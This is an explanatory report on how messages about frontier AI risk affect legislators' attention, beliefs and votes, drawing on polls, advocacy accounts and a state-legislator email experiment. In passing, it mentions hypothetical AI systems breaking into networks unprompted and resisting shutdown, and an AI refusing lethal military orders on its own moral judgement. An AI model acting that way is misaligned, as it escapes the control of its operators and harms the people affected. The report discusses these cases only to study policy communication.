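# Which communication strategies change legislators' views on frontier AI risk

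## What it means to change a legislator's view

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Frontier AI risk is the chance of large-scale harm from those systems. Somebody could use one to cause a catastrophe, people could lose control of one, or, in the most extreme case, humanity could go extinct. Elected legislators decide what the law should require of the companies that build frontier AI, so researchers, companies and campaign groups try to inform or persuade them, often in a single short meeting.

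Advocates have plenty of advice on what to say to a lawmaker about AI. Alon Torres, for instance, offers a one-page card for a 30-minute meeting, with a plan, memorable phrases, replies to common objections and a closing request. It is harder to know afterwards whether the meeting worked. Leticia García Martínez met UK parliamentarians for the campaign group ControlAI between late 2024 and May 2025. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she warns that lawmakers and their staff are polite and will not tell a visitor that the meeting wasted their time. She looks instead at what they do next, such as introducing a colleague, sponsoring an event or supporting the campaign. This is a sensible rule, but people can do all of these things for reasons that have little to do with what they think about AI.

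### The risk and the message

A legislator can worry about AI without having a view on frontier AI risk. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes an April 2026 roundtable where members of a US House subcommittee discussed their fears. James Walkinshaw feared that federal workers were putting sensitive government data into chatbots. William Timmons asked whether the law should ban AI systems from making pornographic images in a real person's likeness. John McGuire worried that an AI system might block American forces from taking lethal action because of its own moral conclusions. Only McGuire's worry comes near the question of who controls a powerful system, but all three men would presumably have said yes if a pollster had asked whether AI concerned them.

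Even a legislator who has the right systems in mind may accept one part of the argument and reject another. The Federation of American Scientists' briefing book on AI (FAS, 2026) borrows a scheme from national security that divides risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. These are, roughly, what could do the harm, what leaves people open to it, and how bad it would be. A lawmaker may agree that losing control of an advanced system would be terrible and still think it almost impossible. FAS also argues that analysis should often focus more on the people, procedures and infrastructure around a model than on the model alone. Two lawmakers may therefore both take the risk seriously but want different rules. One who agrees with FAS may want rules for the hospital that installs a system, while one who fears the model itself may want rules for its developer.

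Messages about the risk differ in several ways at once, and four terms help distinguish these differences. A briefing is a meeting or document that gives a legislator facts and expert judgements. A narrative makes its point through a story. A frame is the aspect of the issue that a message puts first, and the messenger is the person or organisation the legislator hears it from. The example messages below are invented, and all concern the risk that an AI system breaks into computers without permission and its operators cannot stop it.

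| Term | Invented message |
|---|---|
| Briefing | "Companies let AI systems work for hours without supervision. Some systems have entered computers outside their task. Most of the specialists we asked doubt that today's safeguards would hold a more capable system." |
| Narrative | "On Friday night an engineer left an AI system to test some software. By Saturday it was inside a hospital's network, and ambulances had to drive to the next town. She spent the weekend trying to shut it down." |
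| Frame | Security first: "A system that breaks into networks unprompted is a hole in our defences." Jobs first: "A factory that loses its computers for a week cannot pay its staff." |
| Messenger | "We cannot promise that we could switch it off." The lawmaker hears this from the engineer who built the system, or hears the same words from a campaigner. |

Any real message has a form, a frame and a messenger. The story about the hospital could open with national security or with the patients, and a doctor or a senator could tell it. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) identifies three especially prominent frames in American debate about AI policy: economic, geopolitical and ethical. Many advocates of frontier AI regulation prefer the extinction frame, which is not among the three.

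García Martínez gives an example of changing the messenger. If she tells a lawmaker on her own authority that AI poses an extinction risk, she expects the lawmaker to ask how, and she feels she lacks the standing to answer convincingly. So she shows the lawmaker a 2023 statement to the same effect, signed by Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies, and finds that this works much better. But the list of signatories also gives the lawmaker new information about what experts think, so her comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the messenger. A test of that effect would keep the wording the same and change only the speaker.

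### Five outcomes

"Changing a legislator's view" can mean changing at least five things. The least demanding is engagement, which is attention that an observer can record, such as an office opening a link, registering for an event or accepting a meeting. The second is factual knowledge, which a short quiz could measure. The third is belief about the risk, which is how likely and how serious the legislator thinks the harm is. The fourth is policy preference, which is what she would like the law to do about the risk, such as requiring developers to prove that a system is safe before they release it. The fifth is her public position, which she puts on the record through, for example, a signature, a speech, a sponsored bill or a vote.

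A legislator's view can change in stages, and the change can stop at any of them. The knowledge deficit approach, an old and popular model described in *Narratives as tools for influencing policy change*, assumes that each stage leads to the next. It holds that ordinary people do not understand policy as experts do, so experts should teach them the facts, after which they will reasonably accept the experts' position.

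Imagine a state senator whose aide opens an email about frontier AI and clicks through to a fact sheet. The office has engaged, and the senator has learned nothing, because she never saw the email. A month later she sits through a briefing and could now explain correctly why developers struggle to predict what their systems will do. She may still not believe that there is much danger. One of the parliamentarians whom García Martínez met heard the case and replied that if a company were building something unacceptably risky, its board would stop it. Nothing in that reply shows a failure to understand the facts. He or she had a prior belief about company boards, and the facts about AI did not touch it. (Where a lawmaker holds such a belief with great confidence, or where it belongs to a party's identity, facts may do less still.)

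Even if the senator comes to believe in the danger, she may not want a new law. García Martínez also met people who pointed out that governments had not even managed to get videos of suicides off the internet, and asked how anyone could manage something as powerful as AI. For them, a stronger belief in the risk could be a reason to give up. If the senator does want a law, she may still say nothing in public, because her party's leaders oppose it or because a large AI company employs people in her district. Someone who looked only at her voting record would conclude that the briefing had failed.

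A legislator's public position can also change without her belief changing. A senator might sign a letter about extinction risk after reading only the first paragraph, as a favour to a colleague who once helped with her bill. Lawmakers also take cues from their best-informed colleagues and follow when those colleagues change their minds, according to an interview with the political scientist Adam Zelizer published by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. This is reasonable when legislators have too many subjects to master, but it means that a legislator's vote can change without any change in what she knows.

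Which outcome matters most depends on the purpose. A campaign that needs 60 votes by June can accept votes given as favours. Someone who wants lawmakers to respond well to an unforeseen event needs them to understand and believe something, since having signed a bill or letter will not help them judge a new case. Nobody should measure one outcome and claim another, but it is an easy mistake to make. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment that emailed American state legislators about AI and measured clicks on links, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. A later article for a general audience, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), called narratives "at least as persuasive as expert information". The experiment supports a claim about attention, but it did not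 measure whether anyone was persuaded.

### How to read a randomised experiment

García Martínez reports that one in three of the lawmakers she met supported ControlAI's campaign, which meant publicly acknowledging the concern that AI poses an extinction risk. Few of them would have done so if nobody had contacted them, so the campaign as a whole very probably caused some signatures. It is unclear how much the briefing itself contributed, since a two-line letter asking them to sign might have won over half of the same people. Lawmakers who accept a meeting may also be more open to the subject than those who ignore the invitation, in which case the one-in-three rate is a poor guide to the rest of Parliament.

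A randomised experiment deals with both problems. The researcher randomly assigns some legislators to receive the message (the treatment group) and the others to receive nothing or a neutral message (the control group). In a large enough sample, the two groups will be similar in party, seniority, interest in technology, and even traits that nobody thought to measure. If the groups then behave differently by more than chance would explain, the message is the likely cause.

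One person can also randomize which topics he discusses with each legislator. Zelizer met about 75 members of a Southern state legislature and briefed each on four bills, drawn at random from 16 (*Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Niskanen Center). He could then compare support for a bill between members he had briefed on it and members he had briefed on other bills. Theories of lobbying and of legislative committees assume that information changes lawmakers' support for bills, but Zelizer notes in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018) that there was little direct evidence that it does.

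The arithmetic is easiest to see with invented numbers. A charity offers a meeting about frontier AI risk to 400 legislative offices. It sends 200 of them, chosen by lot, an invitation that opens with a story, and sends the other 200 a plain one. In the story group 30 offices accept, or 15%. In the control group 20 accept, or 10%. The effect size is the difference between the two rates:

15% − 10% = 5 percentage points

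The charity could also report a relative change. A rise of five points from a base of 10% is a 50% increase, which sounds much more impressive but describes the same ten extra meetings. Readers need the base rate to convert one figure into the other. Schiff and Schiff report relative changes: compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and narratives raised it by 34%. If 5% of the control offices had engaged, a 34% increase would bring the rate to 6.7%, a gain of less than two points. If 40% had engaged, the same increase would be a gain of nearly 14 points, a difference that would matter a lot to an advocate planning a mailing.

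Luck enters because another draw would have put different offices in each group. Statisticians express this with a standard error, which for the charity's result is

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 200 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 200) ≈ 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from −1.5 to +11.5 points. If the charity repeated the whole exercise many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect.

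This interval includes zero, so the charity has a null result, meaning it cannot distinguish its estimate from no effect. This doesn't show that the story does nothing, because a true effect of ten points, which would double the number of meetings, fits the data about as well as no effect does. With ten times as many offices and the same acceptance rates, the interval would run from about 3 to 7 points and the charity could rule out zero, so what a null result means depends heavily on the size of the study. Looking at both ends of the interval shows which effects the study can rule out. An interval from −1 to +1 points would also be a null result, but it would be far more informative because it would exclude any effect worth paying for.

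Experiments can also understate a message's effect in two ways. First, many measure the effect of sending a message, and people do not read everything they receive. If a quarter of offices open an email and it raises engagement by two points across all offices, the gain among those that opened it is about eight points, assuming an unopened email does nothing. Second, legislators talk to each other. A member who has had a briefing may pass it on to a colleague in the control group, and if both change their minds, the comparison will show no difference between them. Cue-taking of the kind Zelizer's interview describes would therefore tend to hide part of a real effect.

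### Why legislators are hard to study

There are few legislators to study. The US Congress has 535 voting members, and a single state's legislature may have 120. Schiff and Schiff say they chose state legislators partly to get a large enough sample, since the 50 states together have about 7,300. A researcher who wants to learn about members of Congress must either accept a small sample or study other people and argue that the results apply to Congress.

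Legislators are also busy, and researchers have to go through their staff to reach them. *So You Want to Survey a State Legislator?* (Morgan, Roman and colleagues, 2023) describes a Rutgers University team's survey of New Jersey legislators under conditions that should have been ideal. The legislature had passed a law ordering a survey of officials' gender, race and ethnicity, with 109 of its 120 members voting in favour. The survey took less than five minutes and asked nothing political. After two rounds of email, 24% of the legislators had answered, a rate the team calls "abysmal". The team then telephoned the members' chiefs of staff and aides, and the total rose to 55%. They learned from these calls that legislators seldom open their official email themselves.

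In any experiment that works by email, the person who clicks on a link about AI may well be a 24-year-old aide. The click can still matter, because aides decide much of what reaches a legislator's desk, but it is weaker evidence of what the legislator believes than the legislator's own click would be. In the UK, according to García Martínez, an MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and hardly anyone has time to research AI.

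Legislators who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. In New Jersey, 71% of the women in the legislature completed the survey, compared with 47% of the men. With a survey about AI, members interested in the subject may be more likely to reply.

Finally, legislators know that what they say can become public. García Martínez once took notes so frantically that a parliamentarian became uneasy, perhaps, she thinks, because of a remark not meant to be repeated. *Elite Experiments* (2021), a Duck of Minerva blog post on research with foreign-policy elites, reports that people were more willing to take part when they felt safe, for instance because the researchers promised anonymity. Anonymity probably makes legislators franker about their beliefs, but it also prevents anyone from checking their answers against how they later voted.

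## What surveys show legislators already believe about AI

A briefing's effect on a legislator depends partly on what she already believed. Pollsters have asked legislators about AI several times, most recently in early 2026, but mostly about jobs, fraud or who should write the rules, and seldom about losing control of an advanced system. These polls also predate the cyber incidents of summer 2026. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that members of both American parties floated proposals on AI safety after those incidents.

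### Polls from 2026

The pollster Yonder surveyed 102 of the UK's 650 MPs in the first quarter of 2026 for *Persuasion with Precision*, by Teneo, a consultancy that advises companies on communications. Each MP read six arguments against using more AI in the UK and chose the one they thought most likely to persuade MPs. Fraud and abuse came first, with 31%. Another 29% chose the argument that AI is developing much faster than the rules meant to control it and may do large-scale or irreversible harm in ways nobody can predict. The loss of middle-income jobs got 17%.

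Yonder asked MPs to predict which arguments would work on MPs in general, and an MP can expect an argument to persuade her colleagues without believing it herself. This limits the encouragement advocates may take from the result for the argument about irreversible harm, which comes close to frontier AI risk. The margin of error is also roughly nine points either way, too wide to tell whether fraud beat unpredictable harm. Comparisons between the parties are weaker still, because only 21 respondents were Conservatives.

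Polls in Washington have similar problems. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025), 70% of 85 senior congressional staff thought Congress was unlikely to override state AI rules in 2026. That is a forecast of votes, which staff could make whether or not they fear AI. Penta's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) reports a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers, senior staff and other influential people, conducted between February and April 2026. 51% put AI among the three areas most in need of more federal regulation, compared with 34% for cryptocurrencies. But Penta, another consultancy, did not limit the survey to Congress, and respondents who chose AI may have been thinking of deepfakes or chatbots that talk to children rather than frontier risk.

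State legislators seem less settled. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes an anonymous March poll that 40 members of the Ohio General Assembly answered. Of these, 38% were undecided about whether government should use more AI. When asked who should regulate AI, 73% of the Democrats chose the federal government, compared with 28% of the Republicans. Another 40% of the Republicans preferred the states. The apparent partisan split rests on few respondents, since the percentages fit 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, which would make the 73% only 11 people. Only 8% of the Republicans, probably two members, opposed regulation altogether.

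The answers Axios reports also don't include a mix of federal and state rules. When another survey offered congressional aides a "reasonable combination" of the two, 57.5% of Republican aides and 57% of Democratic aides chose it, according to HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*. Leaving out that option may therefore make the parties look more divided than they are. HillFaith doesn't say how many aides replied, so the figures deserve some caution.

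### How local officials' views moved after ChatGPT

The 2026 polls each measured views at a single point in time. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked the same questions of 524 officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The respondents held elected office in counties, municipalities and townships. None was a state legislator or a member of Congress, and Hatz and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to either group.

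The survey asked officials how AI might affect 17 things, in their community or in the country, between 2025 and 2050. For each, they could say whether it would increase or decrease, or in some cases improve or worsen. Across both waves combined, 83% expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation, 64% worse data security, 59% more political polarisation and 53% a weaker democracy, while 62% expected more innovation. The list did not include loss of human control or extinction. The closest item was the probability of a war between great powers, which 56% expected to rise and about a quarter felt unable to judge.

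Officials also rated their agreement with the statement "AI should be regulated by the government". The table shows the share who agreed somewhat or strongly.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

Support rose by 25 points among Republicans and nine among Democrats, although the difference between these increases was not statistically significant. Each wave sampled different people, so the surveys cannot show whether individual officials changed their minds, and events other than ChatGPT's release may also have affected support. Still, an 18-point rise in a year would be surprising if most officials had already held firm views on regulation.

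It is less clear that officials' beliefs about harm changed. Hatz and colleagues found no significant shift on any of the 17 effects, or on specific policies such as a tax on companies' use of robots. But the share of officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% in 2022 to 55% in 2023. The question about overall effect was also the outcome measure for an experiment inside the survey, so what respondents read just before it may have affected some answers. Officials may have become more uneasy about AI in general without changing their minds about any particular danger.

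Officials differed by party much more on AI policy than on what they expected from AI. Republicans were slightly more pessimistic than Democrats about AI's effects on people's health and quality of life, but clearly less willing to regulate it. They also gave less support to rules requiring AI systems to be safe, robust and fair, which 72% of all officials favoured. Persuading a Republican official that AI is dangerous may therefore be easier than persuading them to support regulation.

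### How AI becomes a party issue

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports on a survey emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. Legislative offices in 44 states sent 129 responses, a response rate of about 2%. The sample resembles the full population fairly well, with slightly too many Republicans and perhaps too many members interested in AI. The survey asked what legislators knew about AI, whether they thought its benefits outweigh its risks, and how they would trade ethics and human rights against innovation and American leadership. It found broad support for AI policy in both parties, even for kinds of regulation that one might expect to divide them.

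They also followed the debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, and propose four triggers that can make a new issue partisan. One is how people define the problem. Legislators can treat a faulty policing algorithm as a new technical problem, on which neither party has a fixed position, or as part of the long-running partisan argument about race and policing. Another is the choice of policy tool. Both parties may accept a product-safety rule, but a robot tax that pays for a universal basic income revives their dispute over the size of government.

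A bill's advocates can also make it partisan. Academics can keep both parties engaged where civil rights groups or technology executives might alienate one of them. The last trigger is the policy area under which AI is debated, because the parties already have positions in some areas, such as criminal justice. Sponsors can therefore choose a less partisan area, for instance by presenting a rule on algorithms as a matter of insurance pricing. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", where a subsystem is the people, institutions and habits that have developed around one policy area.

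They studied only laws that passed, so they cannot show that the triggers caused other bills to fail. Still, their account fits what Hatz and colleagues found among local officials, and it suggests how frontier AI risk might divide the parties. Neither party has an established position on whether an AI system could escape human control. But if the proposed remedy is a federal agency that must approve each new model, many Republicans will see it as part of the decades-old argument over federal regulation.

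Jacobson and colleagues think the bipartisan period was already closing, as lobbying became better organised and legislators moved from studying AI to regulating it. At the end of 2024, a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats produced 85 recommendations on AI, and all 24 members signed them. For NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, the journalist Anusha Mathur later used public statements and bills to classify 256 members as critical of AI, positive or mixed. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical. Fewer than 15% of either party took the opposite side.

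The split is real, but Mathur's method probably overstates how much of it is disagreement about AI itself. Sponsoring a bill for stronger safeguards was usually enough to count a member as critical of AI. The categories therefore mix what members think AI will do with what they want the law to do, and Hatz and colleagues had found the parties much closer on the first.

Mathur emailed every member to check her sorting, and she moved a dozen Democrats from critical to mixed, mostly after anxious messages from their press staff. One was Dave Min, who had warned at a roundtable that AI could put "a revolution on our hands". In his reply to Mathur, he praised AI's "tremendous innovation" before turning to the challenges. Min may believe both things, but someone who coded only the roundtable would have recorded a firmer view than his office gave when asked.

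### What members of Congress say about AGI

*What Washington Says About AGI* (2026), a January post on the online forum LessWrong, tries to separate what each member of Congress thinks about frontier AI risk from what they think about AI in general. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work. One language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, searched the web for each member's statements about AI. A second, GPT-4o, scored how seriously the member took AGI, how much they worried about a risk to humanity as a whole, and how far competition with China drove their views. The post then compares these scores with each member's position on a left-right scale.

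The search found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members, or 28% of Congress. Roughly 20 members appeared to take AGI seriously. The post names 21, made up of ten Democrats, ten Republicans and the independent Bernie Sanders. Seven of them, six Republicans and the Democrat Elissa Slotkin, seem to worry only or mainly about losing a race to China, while most of those with the strongest fears for humanity are Democrats. Convincing a member that AGI is coming soon could therefore make her want either to slow AI companies down or to speed them up.

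Scoring by a language model is quick and cheap (the whole exercise costs about $300), but the numbers are easy to over-read. GPT-4o doesn't settle on one answer. It gives several possible scores different probabilities, and the author averages them. If the model puts a 60% probability on a score of 90 and 40% on a score of 30, the member receives

0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = 66.

A score of 66 could mean that a member is moderately worried or that the model could not clearly interpret an ambiguous quotation. The author checked some scores by hand and thought them reasonable but noisy, and found at least one small error in the quotations.

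The larger problem, which better scoring would not solve, is that the models use only members' public statements. A member with no quotations may never have thought about AGI, or may have privately decided that it is nonsense. The 151 members with no quotations could include both kinds, and they matter a great deal to any estimate of how many members are still open to persuasion.

### Are legislators' prior beliefs strong?

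A prior belief can be strong in more than one sense. Confidence is how sure a person is of it, extremity is how far it lies from the middle of the scale, and partisan attachment is how closely it is tied to her party, so that giving it up would mean breaking with her own side. A belief can be strong in one of these senses without being strong in the others. For example, a senator who heard one podcast may think human extinction is likely, which is an extreme view, but hold it with so little confidence that another podcast changes her mind.

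Confidence does the most to determine how far new information should move a reasonable person. Suppose two senators both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and a briefing tells them that experts put it at 50%. The first picked up her figure from the radio and gives it the same weight as the briefing, so she ends halfway between the two, at 30%. The second has studied the subject for years and gives his own estimate 19 times the weight of the briefing:

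(19 × 10% + 1 × 50%) / 20 = 12%

Before the briefing, a pollster would have recorded the same answer from both.

Few of the surveys measure legislators' confidence, and those that come close suggest that most have little. When YouGov polled 108 MPs in May 2023, 44% felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society, according to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). More than half of the local officials in the survey by Hatz and colleagues did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI. ControlAI's staff also got the impression from their briefings that UK parliamentarians knew little about it. The survey figures are at least three years old, and legislators have heard a lot about AI since. Feeling uninformed also doesn't always make a person easy to persuade. For example, the parliamentarian who trusted company boards to stop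 anything too dangerous could have admitted to knowing nothing about AI and still been confident in that view.

Extreme views also look uncommon, at least in the United States. Penta scored 161 candidates in the June 2026 congressional primaries on a scale from −100 (shut AI down) to +100 (unleash it). Democrats averaged −31 and Republicans +34, each about a third of the way from the centre to the end of the scale, though averages can hide a few candidates with extreme views.

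Partisan attachment is growing fastest, and it is more about regulation than risk. Tom McClintock, a Republican from California, wrote to Mathur that AI could transform everyone's quality of life and that "the less government is involved in this, the better". A briefing on how AI might escape control would not answer that objection, because McClintock could accept all of it and still expect government involvement to make things worse.

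Most legislators therefore do not hold strong prior beliefs about frontier AI risk, though many members of Congress are starting to hold them about AI regulation. Probably only a small minority of legislators have firm views about the risk itself. Three of the members of Congress whom *What Washington Says About AGI* lists among the most concerned have technical training: Bill Foster worked with neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning in his seventies. In the UK, more than 125 lawmakers back ControlAI's campaign for the government to recognise superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) as a threat to national and global security, according to Fortune (2026). They make up fewer than one in ten members of the two Houses of Parliament, and some may have signed without being very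 sure.

This judgement could be wrong about the sceptics. Advocates count their supporters and journalists quote the members who speak, but nobody keeps a list of legislators who have considered the danger and dismissed it. A pollster could find them by asking legislators how likely a catastrophic loss of control is and how sure they are of their answer. Researchers have put similar questions to national security professionals. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most respondents judged the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe to be at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI, but only 17% of respondents had ever worked in or for Congress.

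## Experiments that tested AI messages on legislators

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that directly tests whether a message about frontier AI risk changes the views of state or national legislators or their staff, though a trial registry or working paper may contain one. Such an experiment would give the message to a randomly chosen group of legislators, then ask both those who received it and those who did not how likely and how serious they think the harm is. If most legislators have no firm view of the risk, a good briefing should be able to change their answers.

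The most relevant study is a field experiment that Schiff and Schiff ran in late 2021, in which they emailed state legislators about AI and recorded who responded. It is large and careful, and advocates can use it to learn how to get a legislator's attention. But Schiff and Schiff didn't measure what legislators believed, and their messages were about economic competition and ethics rather than extinction or loss of control.

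### Six versions of an email

Schiff and Schiff worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email nearly every state legislative office, more than 7,300 in total. Each email included information about AI or the think tank and invited the legislator to a webinar for state legislators that December. They randomly assigned each office one of six versions of the email, each combining one of three approaches with one of two frames.

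| | Competition frame | Ethics frame |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | A story about growing competition between the US and China | The story of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition |
| Expert information | Neutral facts about AI's economic and geopolitical effects, with a fact sheet | Neutral facts about AI's social and ethical effects, with a fact sheet |
| Control | Background on the think tank, with a link to its website | Background on the think tank, with a link to its website |

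Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if somebody there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. They registered their plans for the study before seeing the data, which makes it harder to test many comparisons and publish only the favorable ones.

The rises of 28% for expert information and 34% for narratives were close enough that Schiff and Schiff called the two equally effective. Many people would have expected expert information to work better, because AI is a technical subject. Governments have tried to cope with it by setting up task forces, paying for fellowships and exchanging staff with companies and universities, all of which assume that legislators mainly lack expertise.

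The frames also worked equally well, and Schiff and Schiff report in an article for a general audience that this held in both parties. They were surprised because politicians usually discuss AI as a source of innovation. In *Setting the Agenda for AI*, the doctoral dissertation that includes the experiment, Schiff (2022) found that ethical concerns had become prominent in federal AI policy but often remained superficial, while economic and geopolitical aims still took priority.

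State legislators may have cared more about ethics than that federal debate suggested. In the follow-up survey of December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues asked them to choose between two statements: that AI's benefits for innovation are tremendous and its social and ethical risks will not be too hard to address, or that those risks are a major concern and innovators need to take them more seriously. Overall, 73% chose the second statement, including 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans. The sample was small, but these figures suggest that most legislators in both parties were open to an ethics frame.

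### How large the effects were

The published summaries of the experiment give only these relative rises, so the table converts them into percentage points for three possible control rates. It also shows how precisely the experiment could have compared stories with facts, assuming each went to about 2,400 offices.

| Control offices that engaged | Gain from expert information | Gain from narratives | Narratives minus expert information (95% interval) |
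|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 points | 1.7 points | −1.1 to +1.7 points |
| 10% | 2.8 points | 3.4 points | −1.3 to +2.5 points |
| 20% | 5.6 points | 6.8 points | −1.3 to +3.7 points |

The control group's engagement rate is unlikely to have been much lower than the rate in the first row. With groups of this size, a 28% rise would be statistically significant in a simple comparison only if at least a little over 4% of control offices engaged. If the control rate was 5%, including a story or a fact sheet in all 7,300 emails would have led 100 to 125 more offices to engage. That is a good return because emails cost almost nothing to send, but more than nine in ten offices would still not have engaged.

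The last column shows that the data can't support the claim that stories and expert information were "equally effective". In the first row, if expert information added 1.4 points, stories could have added anywhere from 0.3 to 3.1 points, which ranges from almost no effect to more than twice the effect of expert information. The range is narrower at higher control rates, but even in the last row, the effect of stories could have been anywhere from a quarter smaller to two-thirds larger than that of expert information.

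An equivalence test can show that two messages work about equally well. Researchers decide beforehand how large a difference would matter in practice, and claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that limit. Without such a test, the safer conclusion is that the experiment gives advocates no strong reason to favor either stories or facts when they want a legislative office to respond to an email.

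The comparison between the frames is somewhat more precise, because half of all the offices received each one. If about 6% of offices engaged overall, the 95% interval would extend roughly 1.1 points either side of the estimate. The finding that party made no difference is weaker, because it depends on comparing the gap between the frames among Republicans with the gap among Democrats, and the interval for that difference is about twice as wide. One party could have been a third more responsive to one of the frames without the experiment reliably detecting it.

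### Which legislatures responded more

Offices in more professional legislatures engaged more. Political scientists often measure professionalism with the Squire Index, which combines staffing, session length and members' pay. Some state legislatures meet for only a month a year, while others have many full-time staff. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma for anyone who wants to inform legislators cheaply, because the legislatures with the least access to information are also the hardest to reach by email.

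But a high engagement rate does not mean that a message is especially powerful. If stories raised engagement from 10% to 13% in professional legislatures and from 4% to 5.2% in the others, the relative increase would be 30% in both cases. Professional legislatures may engage more because they have more people to read the mail. The lottery also did not assign legislators to states, so other differences between states such as California and Wyoming could explain the pattern.

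The same caution applies to the finding that offices engaged more in states that had not yet legislated on AI. Legislators in those states may have been curious about a new subject, while legislators elsewhere felt they had already dealt with it. If so, advocates have lost some of that advantage, because the number of states without an AI law has almost certainly fallen since 2021.

The experiment did not separate legislators with entrenched beliefs from the rest, so it cannot show whether messages work best on those who have not made up their minds. A state's experience with AI legislation is a poor measure of how strongly any one member holds prior beliefs. Most members of a legislature that has passed an AI law may have followed a colleague's lead and soon forgotten the bill, and a member in a state with no such law may have spent years forming an opinion.

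### From a click to a belief

Schiff and Schiff set out to study attention, and clicks are a reasonable measure of it. But Schiff's dissertation and the pair's article for a general audience both draw conclusions that go beyond attention. The dissertation concludes that advocates can use persuasive narratives "to influence legislators about AI policy", although it calls the data from the experiment "engagement data".

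A click doesn't show what a legislator thinks about AI risk. A legislator who thinks fears about AI are nonsense might open the fact sheet to see what the think tank is arguing, and one who already agrees with it might delete the email. The person who clicked may also have been an aide.

The links also differed between groups. The treatment emails linked to a story or a fact sheet, while the control emails linked to the website of an organisation that most recipients had probably never heard of. Part of the rise in clicks may only show that people would rather read about a wrongful arrest, or a page of facts, than about a think tank. Webinar registrations are a better sign of interest in AI policy than clicks, because every email carried the same invitation.

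Two stories are also a small sample for judging stories in general. The arrest of Robert Williams has a victim and a plain injustice, whereas competition between the US and China is a story only in a loose sense. An alarming fact sheet might easily outperform a dull story. Researchers would need several stories and several fact sheets on each theme to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the particular example.

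One think tank backed all the emails, so the experiment cannot show how much the messenger matters. The follow-up survey suggests it might matter a good deal. Jacobson and colleagues asked legislators to rank seven groups by how important it is to listen to them on AI policy. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, by a full standard deviation. On AI's ethical and social effects, however, members of both parties on average ranked academics and think tanks second. An email from a technology company might therefore have divided the parties, even though the think tank's emails did not.

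A frame that attracts attention can also fail to win votes. Jacobson and colleagues describe a 2019 Idaho bill on the software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. The bill's supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. Opponents denied that it was, or answered that the existing bail system was worse. The sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, then argued instead that the public at least needed "to see inside the black box". He agreed to remove the bill's requirement that the software be free from bias, and the amended bill passed unanimously.

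A story may also have helped. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union told legislators about a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in decisions on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Some members who had opposed the bill then took an interest. But the bill's frame and content changed together, and legislators heard the story in the same debate, so nobody can tell which of the three won the votes. A researcher would have to vary them separately, as Schiff and Schiff did with their emails. For advocates, the case suggests that legislators from both parties may click on a story about facial recognition and still divide over it when it comes with a bill on racial bias.

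### What the emails leave open about frontier AI

The experiment took place in 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT's release, when an email about AI was probably a novelty in many state legislators' offices and hardly any legislators had a party line to follow. An advocate who sent the same emails in 2026 would compete with many others for attention, but would also be writing to people who had used AI and worried about it. The first change could make the emails less effective and the second could make them more effective, and the 2021 results cannot show which effect is stronger.

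The content matters more. Robert Williams's arrest happened, and a legislator can understand what was wrong with it without knowing how facial recognition works. An advocate warning about human extinction has no past case to report. She can invent a scenario, or describe a smaller incident and explain why she thinks it points to something worse. Either might work well, but legislators could reject the scenario as science fiction and the incident as a fault that engineers will soon fix. The email about Williams did not have to overcome these objections about probability.

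Framing AI as a competition with China could backfire on advocates of frontier AI regulation. Some of the members of Congress who take AGI most seriously conclude that America must reach it before China does. A story about this rivalry could therefore attract many people to a webinar but leave them less willing to slow AI companies down, and it would still look successful if judged only by registrations.

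### Why nobody has the answer on beliefs

Clicks are much easier to measure than beliefs because an office that ignores an email still counts as a result. Schiff and Schiff could therefore use data from more than 7,300 offices. Researchers need answers to measure beliefs, and only 129 offices replied to the follow-up survey.

Jacobson and colleagues used the replies mainly to compare the parties. Suppose that they had used them to find out whether the emails had changed anyone's mind. If the 129 had come evenly from the three approaches, about 86 would have received a story or facts and 43 a control email. On a question to which 73% gave the same answer, the standard error of the difference between the two groups would be

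√(0.73 × 0.27 × (1/86 + 1/43)) ≈ 0.083, or 8.3 percentage points.

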